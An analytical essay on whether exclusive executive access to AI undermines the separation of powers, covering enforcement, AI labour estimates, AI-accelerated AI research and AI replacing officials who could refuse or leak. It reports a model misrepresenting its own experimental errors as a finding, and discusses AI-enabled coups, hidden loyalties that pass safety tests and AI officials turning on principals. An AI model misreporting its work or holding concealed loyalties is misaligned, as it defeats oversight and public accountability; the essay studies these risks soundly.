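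Finding every violation is much easier than punishing them all. A million new immigration cases would need judges, lawyers and places to hold people, which the software can't supply. The government would more likely have a complete list of violators and the capacity to pursue only a small fraction of them. That could be worse than the uniform enforcement Rozenshtein describes. Robert Jackson, then the attorney general, warned federal prosecutors in 1940 against choosing a person and then looking for an offence. With a complete list, finding the offence would take seconds, and *Heckler* would still protect the decision to leave everyone else alone.

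None of this requires a secret or superior model. Rozenshtein's examples include FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers and screens 600 billion transactions a day, and Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to state police as well as federal agencies. Only the government has the power to prosecute and the tax and immigration records. Giving Congress equally good AI would not take either away. To limit them, Congress would have to reduce the penalties, restrict the use of the records or cut the funding.

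Rozenshtein's third mechanism, information dominance, relies on the rule that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Until now, each extra message cost money and staff time. In the lecture's 2027 scenario, a scandal breaks and a White House system floods social media with personalised material. A parent in Ohio sees invented local crime statistics, while a law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. The government also persuades platforms to make news of congressional hearings harder to find.

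The volume of text AI can produce is the least convincing part of this argument. Pruet and colleagues estimate that America's AI chips could already produce, in a single day, several times the text of every book ever written. But the president's opponents can generate as many messages as the president can, and readers have no more time to read them than before. Pressure on the platforms would be more dangerous, but it comes from the government's power over companies rather than from AI. It also has legal limits that the lecture doesn't mention. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech. Congress's annual spending laws also forbid agencies to pay for unauthorised publicity or propaganda, and the Government Accountability Office rules on complaints. Exclusive access would become important if one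 model were far more persuasive than any other.

### Ten thousand agents

A rough calculation shows where extra labour would change the balance. An agent here is a model that works through a task of many steps without a person prompting each one. Suppose that:

- the executive runs 10,000 agents day and night for a year, which gives 10,000 × 24 × 365 = 87.6 million hours;
- an agent's hour is worth a tenth of a skilled person's hour, allowing for mistakes, repetition and idle time, which leaves about 8.8 million useful hours;
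- a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

The agents then do the work of about 4,380 skilled people. The table compares this with groups of different sizes. All the staff numbers are round assumptions.

| Group | Assumed staff | Staff hours a year | Agents' useful hours, compared with staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian executive branch | 2 million | 4 billion | 0.2% |
| White House staff | 400 | 800,000 | 11 times |
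| Congress's members' and committee staff | 15,000 | 30 million | 29% |
| One investigating committee | 50 | 100,000 | 88 times |

The agents add little to the executive branch as a whole, but for the White House they are equivalent to hiring eleven more people for each one already there. A president could order a department to assign 4,380 officials to a project, but those officials would have their own managers and professional rules, and some might object. The agents' advantage is that a few people can direct their labour on their own.

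The factor of eleven depends heavily on the assumed value of an agent's hour. If an agent's hour were worth half a skilled person's, the White House would get about 55 times its present labour. Someone also has to check the work. If checking takes only a tenth as long as a person would need to do the job, checking 8.8 million hours of work would take about 880,000 hours, more than the 400 staff work in a year. The White House could reach the full elevenfold gain only by hiring checkers, letting agents check each other or using work that nobody had read carefully. Some administrations might accept such work for press statements, but using it in a legal filing would be reckless.

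Suppose Congress also had 10,000 agents of the same quality. If it shared them equally among its 535 members, each would get about 19 agents, or the labour of eight people. That would help a congressional office, but far less than the White House's agents helped it. If Congress instead assigned all of them to one committee with 50 staff, the committee's labour would grow proportionally far more than the White House's did. Congress can therefore match the concentration of effort, but only after its members agree on who directs the agents and what to investigate, which the president can decide alone.

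With AI agents equal to the executive's, Congress could respond to large volumes of documents, compare thousands of budget lines and draft a detailed bill as quickly as the White House drafts an order. The added labour would restore any check that had failed because Congress had too many documents to review. It would not get withheld documents released or give Congress a president's power to act first.

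### How good the labour is

Current models are too uneven to replace a skilled official on most complete jobs. Epoch AI tests them on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment.

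While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This kind of mistake would be particularly bad in a government office, where an agent examining an agency's spending might report its own error as waste, and an official who didn't check could repeat the claim to Congress.

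Evidence about what AI can't do goes out of date quickly. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. But the newest Claude model, Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, 17 points above the best score in a report published about three weeks earlier. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from its October tests because a model could now usually do it at the first attempt.

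Models also fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four variants four times. That figure averaged 85.8 percent.

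If a model made mistakes at random 3 percent of the time, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. An agency can therefore learn which jobs to keep away from the model. But ten thousand copies of one model, unlike ten thousand officials, are likely to be wrong about the same things, so using some copies to check the others will miss many of the mistakes.

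The test probably makes models look less reliable than they would be at government paperwork. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Individual human testers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes a model that often works at an expert's level but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors. His description seems more useful than the test for work such as legal drafting, which rarely involves interpreting images.

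### How much the government uses it

The executive's use of AI is growing fast from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the government's 2025 inventory listed five times as many uses as the 2023 one. Nearly 60 percent of those with a known status were still in testing or not yet operating. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in 2023 and 282 in 2024.

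Some of the growth in reported federal AI use cases comes from better record-keeping. Brookings puts the increase for 2025 at 69 percent, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105 percent, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected both greater use and better reporting, as well as a change at NASA. NASA's count rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase on Brookings' figures.

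According to Gallup figures reported by Semafor, 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025. About 21 percent used it frequently, compared with about a quarter of private-sector employees. Gallup's discussion includes state workers, so these figures are only a rough guide to AI use in federal agencies.

Brookings blames the slow pace on difficult purchasing rules, a shortage of technical staff and a culture that discourages risk. Agencies also start planning their budgets 18 months ahead, so the model they had in mind may be obsolete by the time the budget takes effect. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, saying that AI is available to agencies but they are unable to use it.

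These delays are good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole executive branch, but weaker evidence about the White House, because 400 people can change how they work much faster than two million can. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a small team with the president's backing, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs, according to Rozenshtein. That model was about a year and a half old, and anyone could download it. The public count of AI uses leaves out this team's work and anything agencies cannot disclose.

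The count shows that agencies are using AI for enforcement. Brookings finds that 170 of the Justice Department's listed uses, or 54 percent, support law enforcement, as do 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. Across the government, more than 85 percent of operating high-impact systems lacked some of the safeguard information that the White House budget office requires. The executive has trouble keeping track of its own systems, so an outside committee working from the same inventory would know even less.

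Congress lags the executive by less than one might expect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 both chambers had approved commercial chatbots for official work, and staff were using them to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A Senate memo published by 404 Media makes Microsoft's Copilot available to every employee and approves Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

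The weaknesses are in specialised and secure work. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told the House in March that its AI centre had no dedicated staff or budget, and that security reviews of new tools took too long for such a fast-changing technology. In the same month, GAO had five AI tools in regular use, but its general tool for staff was still a late-stage prototype. These are ordinary problems that money and faster reviews could fix.

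### Electricity and computers were general too

The best historical objection to the idea that AI's breadth makes it different in kind is that electricity and computers reached every part of government, and Congress and the courts survived both. If breadth alone could end the separation of powers, it should have done so by now. Both technologies helped the executive grow. Rozenshtein credits computing with making the modern administrative state possible, and computers also let the NSA search telegrams for Americans' names. But the other branches had electricity and computers too, and where the executive misused them, Congress eventually wrote new laws.

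The most persuasive reply is that earlier machines, like the NSA's, still needed officials to do the thinking. More computers let each official handle more records, but the number of capable, willing officials still limited what a president could attempt. AI can also make some of the decisions, so a president who can get more of it by adding chips depends less on finding those officials.

This reply is right about how AI differs from a computer, but it describes a better model than the executive has. As long as someone must check most of the important work, the number of trustworthy people will still be the limit, as it was with computers.

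## Does the advantage reinforce itself?

Three feedback loops could turn the executive's early access to AI into a growing lead. In a technical loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In a political loop, the executive uses AI to gain the money, authority or secrecy that protects its access. In an information loop, using AI produces data and experience that make later use more effective.

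The technical loop, in which AI models help build better ones, could be by far the most powerful form of reinforcement, and it had probably begun inside at least one AI company by late 2026. But it benefits whoever trains the models, and the executive branch is not known to train any frontier models. The executive's advantage can reinforce itself mainly through politics and its records, as it did to some extent with earlier classified technologies.

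### AI that helps to build AI

The technical loop starts when a company's researchers use their newest model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. They find better training methods sooner and can train a better model on the same chips. That model does more of the research, which speeds up the next improvements. In the extreme case, models would design and train their successors with little human help.

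Nuclear weapons and signals intelligence both had a weak version of this loop, through computers. In 1945 and 1946, Los Alamos scientists used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, for hydrogen bomb calculations. The weapons laboratories kept buying the fastest machines available, which helped to pay for faster ones. IBM built the NSA a codebreaking computer called Harvest, delivered in 1962. But these machines only did arithmetic and sorted data, so people still had to design each new bomb and computer. IBM could also sell much of what it learned to other customers. The loop was even weaker for satellites. Film from the CORONA spy satellites showed engineers how well the cameras worked, but the engineers still had to invent better ones.

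### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

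The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The speed-up is 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely on its own.

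Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is understandable for a company with a lead, but the redactions leave Congress no better able than the public to judge how strong the feedback loop is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

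A doubling would also be a bigger change than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A simplified version of the reasoning goes like this:

- Suppose that better software and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each a year. To double the total from two units to four, with computing power still adding one, software has to add three.
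- Software research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it with the same chips takes nine times the labour.
- The easiest improvements go first, so the labour needed keeps growing.

Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so the two numbers may agree partly by luck.

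Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October. According to Decrypt, the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The model described in the report scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

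By 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, that term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is much weaker than AI that builds its successor alone. Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the work needed to maintain the old pace without increasing it.

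OpenAI's figures suggest a sharp acceleration but do not show what caused it. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how well a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before it is trained to be a useful assistant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this measure has improved about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. Bigger models or better data could have produced some of that improvement, whether or not AI systems did the research.

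AI progress has sped up before, when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason step by step. METR's comparison period starts around then, so Anthropic's doubling seems to come on top of that acceleration.

The evidence suggests that the loop has begun at Anthropic, but not that it is strong everywhere. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the speed-up there. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

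### Will the loop keep getting faster?

A feedback loop can also slow down. Many models of AI progress depend on r, a measure of how quickly software improvements get harder to find. One common estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs such as labour. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, an r above 1 means that each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and progress explodes within months. With r below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration dies out.

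Estimates of r from past data may be too high. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so companies may credit better software with gains that came partly from extra computing power. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company calculates in the usual way that its new software is about three times as efficient, but finds it only 2.5 times as efficient when tested with the previous year's computing power. Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, thinks the real correction is probably small and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

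The other constraint is chips, which a company uses for both the final training run and the many experiments before it. The final run is less of an obstacle than most people thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

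Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concentrates on the experiments, using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research chips^0.45

If AI triples the useful labour but the company gets no more chips for experiments, progress rises by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If the company triples those chips too, progress triples. A company whose AI does more research therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips. After allowing for these purchases, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80 percent.

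If Tadepalli is right, the technical loop depends partly on money and the supply of chips, and governments can influence both. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a cap that would let companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement by AI, by about a year. They present this as a safety measure, but a president who controls who gets chips could also use that control to help a favoured company.

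Forecasts differ widely. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

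Recent surprises have mostly favoured the faster forecasts. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. I still don't put much trust in any particular date, because a small change in r or the supply of chips moves it by years.

### Who gets the benefit?

However fast the loop runs, its benefits go first to whoever trains the models. When the NSA used Mythos to look for weak points in networks, it got a list of them but did not learn how to train a better Mythos. Using the model early also did not entitle the agency to the next one any sooner, or prevent analysts from losing access to Mythos 5 in June.

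The agency's lead over Congress also can't exceed the company's lead over its own customers, because nobody can use a model that the company hasn't trained yet. Companies are some way ahead of their customers. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. So companies, rather than the president, probably had the most exclusive access to frontier AI in December 2026.

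The technical loop can still help the executive indirectly, because a fixed head start is worth more when a company's progress speeds up. The agency's advantage would then grow, but not by reinforcing itself, since the agency did nothing to cause the growth. The company could end the advantage by giving Congress the model on the same day as the agency.

To run the loop itself, the executive would have to train frontier models. A copy of a company's model would be a good starting point, because the executive could use it to do AI research. But it would also need people who know how to train frontier models and enough chips for thousands of experiments. In May 2026 the spy agencies were short of chips even for running models, and research would need far more. The quickest route would be to take over one or more companies, with their staff and data centres.

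### How access could narrow

Forethought describes how this could happen in stages, as fewer projects stay at the frontier and fewer people within each project can use its best models. Three pressures would reduce the number of projects. Training would become so expensive that only the largest organisations could pay for it. The first project to automate AI research may increase its lead over the others. A government worried about terrorists or foreign rivals might merge the leading projects into one to improve security or pool their chips. Forethought thinks such centralisation could produce a lead of many years.

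Access within a project narrows for different reasons. In 2025 many employees could use lightly restricted versions of a model some months before the public got a more limited one. Forethought expects companies to withhold the most dangerous skills, such as weapons design and hacking, first from the public and then from most of their own staff. A chief executive could demand an exception to be more productive, and a president could demand one on national-security grounds. As AI replaces researchers, fewer people need access for their work, until perhaps only a few senior leaders know how capable the newest model is.

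So far the number of leading projects has not shrunk. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three companies made the strongest public models in December 2026. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on the capabilities index. If the technical loop were already putting one company far ahead, its public models would probably be much better than the others, unless the company was holding its best ones back.

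The argument from rising costs also looks weaker after Kaplan's disclosure. If a company can train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, more organisations can afford the computing power, though they still need the expertise. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the best ones may have needed more operations.

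The evidence about access within companies is mixed. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos fit Forethought's prediction, as do the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. But both companies have also become more open about their internal progress, and have published loss figures that include unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. All of this disclosure is voluntary. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that even METR did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

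Forethought illustrates the worst case with a story set in 2030, in which the US government has put all frontier AI development under one official, who gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI that obeys only that official. The government then owns the technical loop, but the official soon turns it against the president. Centralizing development in this way would require a political decision, because even great skill in using a company's model would not give the government control of the company.

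### Using AI to protect access to AI

In the political loop, an agency uses its access to AI to argue for more access. Suppose an agency has 30 days of early access to each model and wants 90. It asks a model to search its incident reports for supporting cases, draft a classified justification and predict which legislators will object. If the request succeeds, the agency will have the next model for three months before most of its critics do, and can spend some of that time preparing its next request. Forethought worries about a more extreme form, in which a head of state uses exclusive access to AI to plan political strategy and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

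Earlier technologies also helped the executive win support for them. The bomb's importance brought it hidden funding and a joint committee of Congress that wanted more bombs, and signals intelligence has kept its authority partly because it is useful. The executive protected its advantage in satellite images by buying all of IKONOS's capacity over Afghanistan. AI differs in that it could itself do some of the arguing and planning that people had to do in these cases.

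There is no public evidence that the executive's advantage in AI has reinforced itself. The president gained a good deal of control over frontier AI in 2026 through the June order, the export controls and the June memorandum, but officials could have drafted all of these without AI. The technology's obvious importance seems to have been enough to bring about that control, as it was with the atomic bomb.

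AI would add little to the executive's secrecy, because officials can already classify documents without persuading anyone. It would help more when the executive has to win an argument over a budget or a new law, but its opponents can use AI too. The spy agencies also needed Congress to approve $9 billion for chips, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. A majority that wanted to stop the agencies from extending their lead could refuse their next request, provided it knew what the money was for.

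### What an agency learns by using AI

The information loop itself benefits the user. Suppose an immigration agency uses a model to look for fraud in applications. Investigators check the cases it flags and record which ones were fraudulent. The agency can test the next model against those results, or train a model on them, and so find more fraud with fewer false alarms. Its staff also learn which tasks the model does badly. As results improve, they use it for more cases, which produce more records.

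Among earlier classified technologies, signals intelligence had the most strongly self-reinforcing advantage. Intercepting messages to a person on a watch list revealed who had written to them, and some of those people became new targets. Codebreakers also used messages they had already read to guess the wording of others. Satellite photographs became more useful as the archive grew, because analysts could compare new images with old ones and spot a missile site built in the past month. The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices before it stopped testing in 1992, and its laboratories still check computer models of the weapons against the measurements, which a country without such tests cannot buy.

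A congressional committee is in a similar position with AI. It can rent the same model the agency uses, but it does not have the tax files, the intercepted messages or ten years of investigators' corrections. The spread of AI does not close that gap, so the continuity argument is wrong about diffusion on this point, although the executive's control of records is much older than AI.

The information loop probably makes the executive steadily better at particular jobs, without the runaway growth that is possible in the technical loop. The gains are narrow, since learning to detect immigration fraud does not help the White House win a budget dispute. A new general model may also do better on its first day than an old one that an agency has spent a year adapting, which would make some of the agency's experience worthless. The loop also depends on good records of what the agency's systems did,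 which many agencies have trouble keeping.

### A simple model of a lead

Feedback enlarges a lead and diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, shrinks it. Suppose that each happens at a steady rate. Then

L(t) = L(0) × e^((a − d)t)

where L(0) is the lead at the start, L(t) is the lead after t months, a is the monthly rate at which feedback enlarges it, and d is the monthly rate at which diffusion shrinks it. The table shows what happens to a lead of three months over two years. All the rates are invented.

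| Situation | a | d | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback is stronger than diffusion | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.2 months |
| Diffusion is stronger than feedback | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.5 months |
| No feedback, slow diffusion | 0 | 0.02 | 1.9 months |
| No feedback, no diffusion | 0 | 0 | 3.0 months |
| Feedback, no diffusion | 0.05 | 0 | 10.0 months |

In the top row, (0.05 − 0.02) × 24 = 0.72, and 3 × e^0.72 ≈ 6.2. Swapping the rates changes only the sign of the exponent, but it makes the final lead about a quarter as long. The lead grows whenever a is greater than d, however slightly, and shrinks whenever a is less than d.

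An agency that only uses a company's models is closest to the third row. The technical loop adds nothing to its value of a, so its lead shrinks as the technology spreads. It can slow that spread, and so lower d, by political means, such as getting a longer head start written into the rules or keeping the list of trusted partners short. If it stopped the spread entirely, it would reach the fourth row, where the lead lasts but does not grow. Only a government that trained its own frontier models and kept others from catching up would be in the last row.

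Real rates would change over time. In the technical loop, a would rise if r were above 1 and fall if r were below 1. If the lead frightened China, China would probably spend more on closing it. The formula also measures only how good the models are, so it leaves out the executive's records.

The few available measurements do not show a clearly growing lead. Open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones in both late 2025 and December 2026. But these comparisons cover only models the public can test, so they would not show whether a company's unreleased models were increasing its lead.

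## Does AI free the executive from people who can refuse or leak?

In December 2026 the executive still needed people to check, sign and carry out most of its important work, so AI had not freed it from those who might refuse or leak. But AI can shrink the staff an operation needs and help a president watch those who remain. Of the arguments that exclusive access differs in kind, this one comes closest to describing a check that could fail completely. If no person did the work, a congressional committee would have no whistleblower to hear from, even if it hired more auditors.

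### Why a large staff is a check

Most of the people who limited earlier secret programmes had no formal power over them. The CIA's general counsel ended the agency's part in monitoring drug-related calls by objecting that it was illegal, and Justice Department officials changed the warrantless surveillance programme in 2004 by threatening to resign. Others, such as Edward Snowden, leaked classified information. Presidents had to take such people into account because the programmes could not run without them.

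O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why an official might resist an order. Federal law protects employees who refuse to break the law, a later president's prosecutors could charge those who obeyed, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. Much resistance is quieter. Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer at the Justice Department, describes career civil servants who delay an instruction, misinterpret it or don't know what the president wants. In 1952 President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

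Staff who can refuse or leak are an unreliable check. Telegraph company employees and NSA analysts handled Americans' telegrams for thirty years before the public found out. Officials can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that giving a president more control over the bureaucracy would have real benefits.

Even so, numbers matter. In Rozenshtein's example, the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has one chance in a thousand of disclosing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N people does so within a year is

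1 − 0.999^N

which is about 86 percent for 2,000 people and 2 percent for 20. Over ten years it is still only 18 percent for the group of 20. The rate is invented, and the history of the telegrams suggests that it may be too high. Many people on a secret project also know too little to expose it. But the formula leaves out one advantage of a small team, which is that a leader can find 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000.

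### A model of the president's wishes

Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president may control every executive branch decision. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted this theory. People usually argue about whether a president can fire officials who disobey, but Rozenshtein thinks legal power was never the main obstacle to this control, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. In the October 2025 lecture, he argues that AI could make the theory workable for the first time.

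Developers would train a model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Agencies would then run their memos and recommendations through it. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where it guessed wrong. Presidents can now attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. With such a model, a president could have an "opinion" on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food without ever having thought about either.

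Rozenshtein gave more detail in Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation recorded in December 2025. Officials would have to consult the model, which the two call an "oracle", before adopting a policy. The model would add least in the White House, where people already know what the president thinks, and most in remote parts of the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein guesses that decisions about individual cases, such as benefits or import fees, make up 99 percent of the executive's work by volume. A model could already score every asylum application, and its operators could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone. A president who wants either result today needs many asylum officers to cooperate. With the model, the president would mainly need the few people who choose the setting, although applicants could still appeal.

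A president could also use AI to watch employees without replacing any of them. The Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies about leaving their jobs, and later used AI to assess their emails about weekly accomplishments. Rozenshtein notes that the government could use the same technology to search every message on its systems for dissent, and that Meta could not forbid such uses of an open model.

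In a proposal titled *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the military lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger gain to come from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office, with separate agents for subjects such as defence and finance. This would weaken officials' power to decide what the president hears. Most rules on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. But DiNapoli notes that the Presidential Records Act may cover the president's prompts and the model's answers. If so, the system could leave better evidence than a conversation between a president and an aide.

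### Goldsmith's objections

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2004 and was among the officials prepared to resign over warrantless surveillance. His first objection is that a president's preferences may be too unstable for a model to learn. In September 2025 the US military struck a suspected drug boat from Venezuela twice, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's words would have given the commander the right instruction. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable and that he may have none on some questions, and Goldsmith replied that this was his point.

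Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to do better than the people it replaces. It might do so on obscure questions, since nobody near the president is thinking about them. That is a fair answer, but if the president has said contradictory things, or nothing, whoever trains the model decides which statements count. Some of the control that officials lost would go to those technicians instead of the president.

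Goldsmith also argues that presidents learn from deliberation because agencies bring them new facts. A model that only imitates a president's existing opinions would leave out those facts. Rozenshtein calls the need for deliberation an empirical question and warns against assuming that people do anything AI cannot. That may be right, but a model that brings a president new facts is an adviser, as in DiNapoli's proposal, not a copy of the president's views.

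The third objection is that a sensible president might want the defence department's model to learn from a trusted defence secretary, who might prefer to train it on someone more expert. Rozenshtein accepted this but thought delegation would still strengthen the president. It probably would, because the president chooses the secretary, but each expert brought in this way is another person who could refuse.

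Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it could not do so on the scale of the thought experiment. Agencies have struggled even to keep a list of their AI systems, which supports Goldsmith's view.

### Does Rozenshtein's concession give up the argument?

During the conversation Rozenshtein offered a "less flashy" version of the thesis, in which AI is the next advance in information technology, which has always strengthened presidents. Rozenshtein was content for people to call it "a difference in degree, not in kind", as long as they agreed that the difference was large. Even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal to lawyers. This is a retreat from the lecture's claim that the presidency would be structurally transformed.

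In the near term, a president with better information and an AI that answers questions well would still depend on people to act. Congress could strengthen this existing check by better protecting employees who refuse orders or report wrongdoing.

But Rozenshtein was comparing the size of AI's effect with that of earlier technologies, not asking whether a check can still work. In Rozenshtein's own example, Lincoln used the telegraph to send orders to General George McClellan, who "could happily ignore them". If software carries out the order itself, no one is there to ignore it. A team cut from 2,000 people to 20 is a weaker check, but once software replaces the last 20, the check is gone for that task, however well the law protects whistleblowers. The executive could reach that point gradually, one task at a time. The concession is therefore compatible with a later difference in kind.

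### Staff who are loyal to one person

By May 2026 Rozenshtein, writing with O'Keefe and Winter, was again imagining a larger change, in which a president would command a swarm of "loyal robotic bureaucrats", AI agents that could do any computer-based job as well as a human expert. Such agents would not leak, because the government would have to build them to protect its secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues say that scandals including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out solely because employees or officers spoke up.

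They add that officials may give AI their most controversial work for this reason. If so, the average amount of automation in government would be a poor guide to the danger. An agency could keep 95 percent of its staff and still hand over to AI the few jobs that someone would have refused. It might also be hard to prove who was responsible if, for example, an AI agent sent by the government hacked a rival politician.

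Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, takes the argument furthest. Seizing power has always required supporters, including soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the government running. The paper argues that leaders could replace these people with AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law or an institution. A head of state might order this loyalty openly, or developers might hide it in a system that passes its safety tests. A hidden loyalty would threaten a president as much as Congress, since the system might serve someone at the company that built it. The paper's proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

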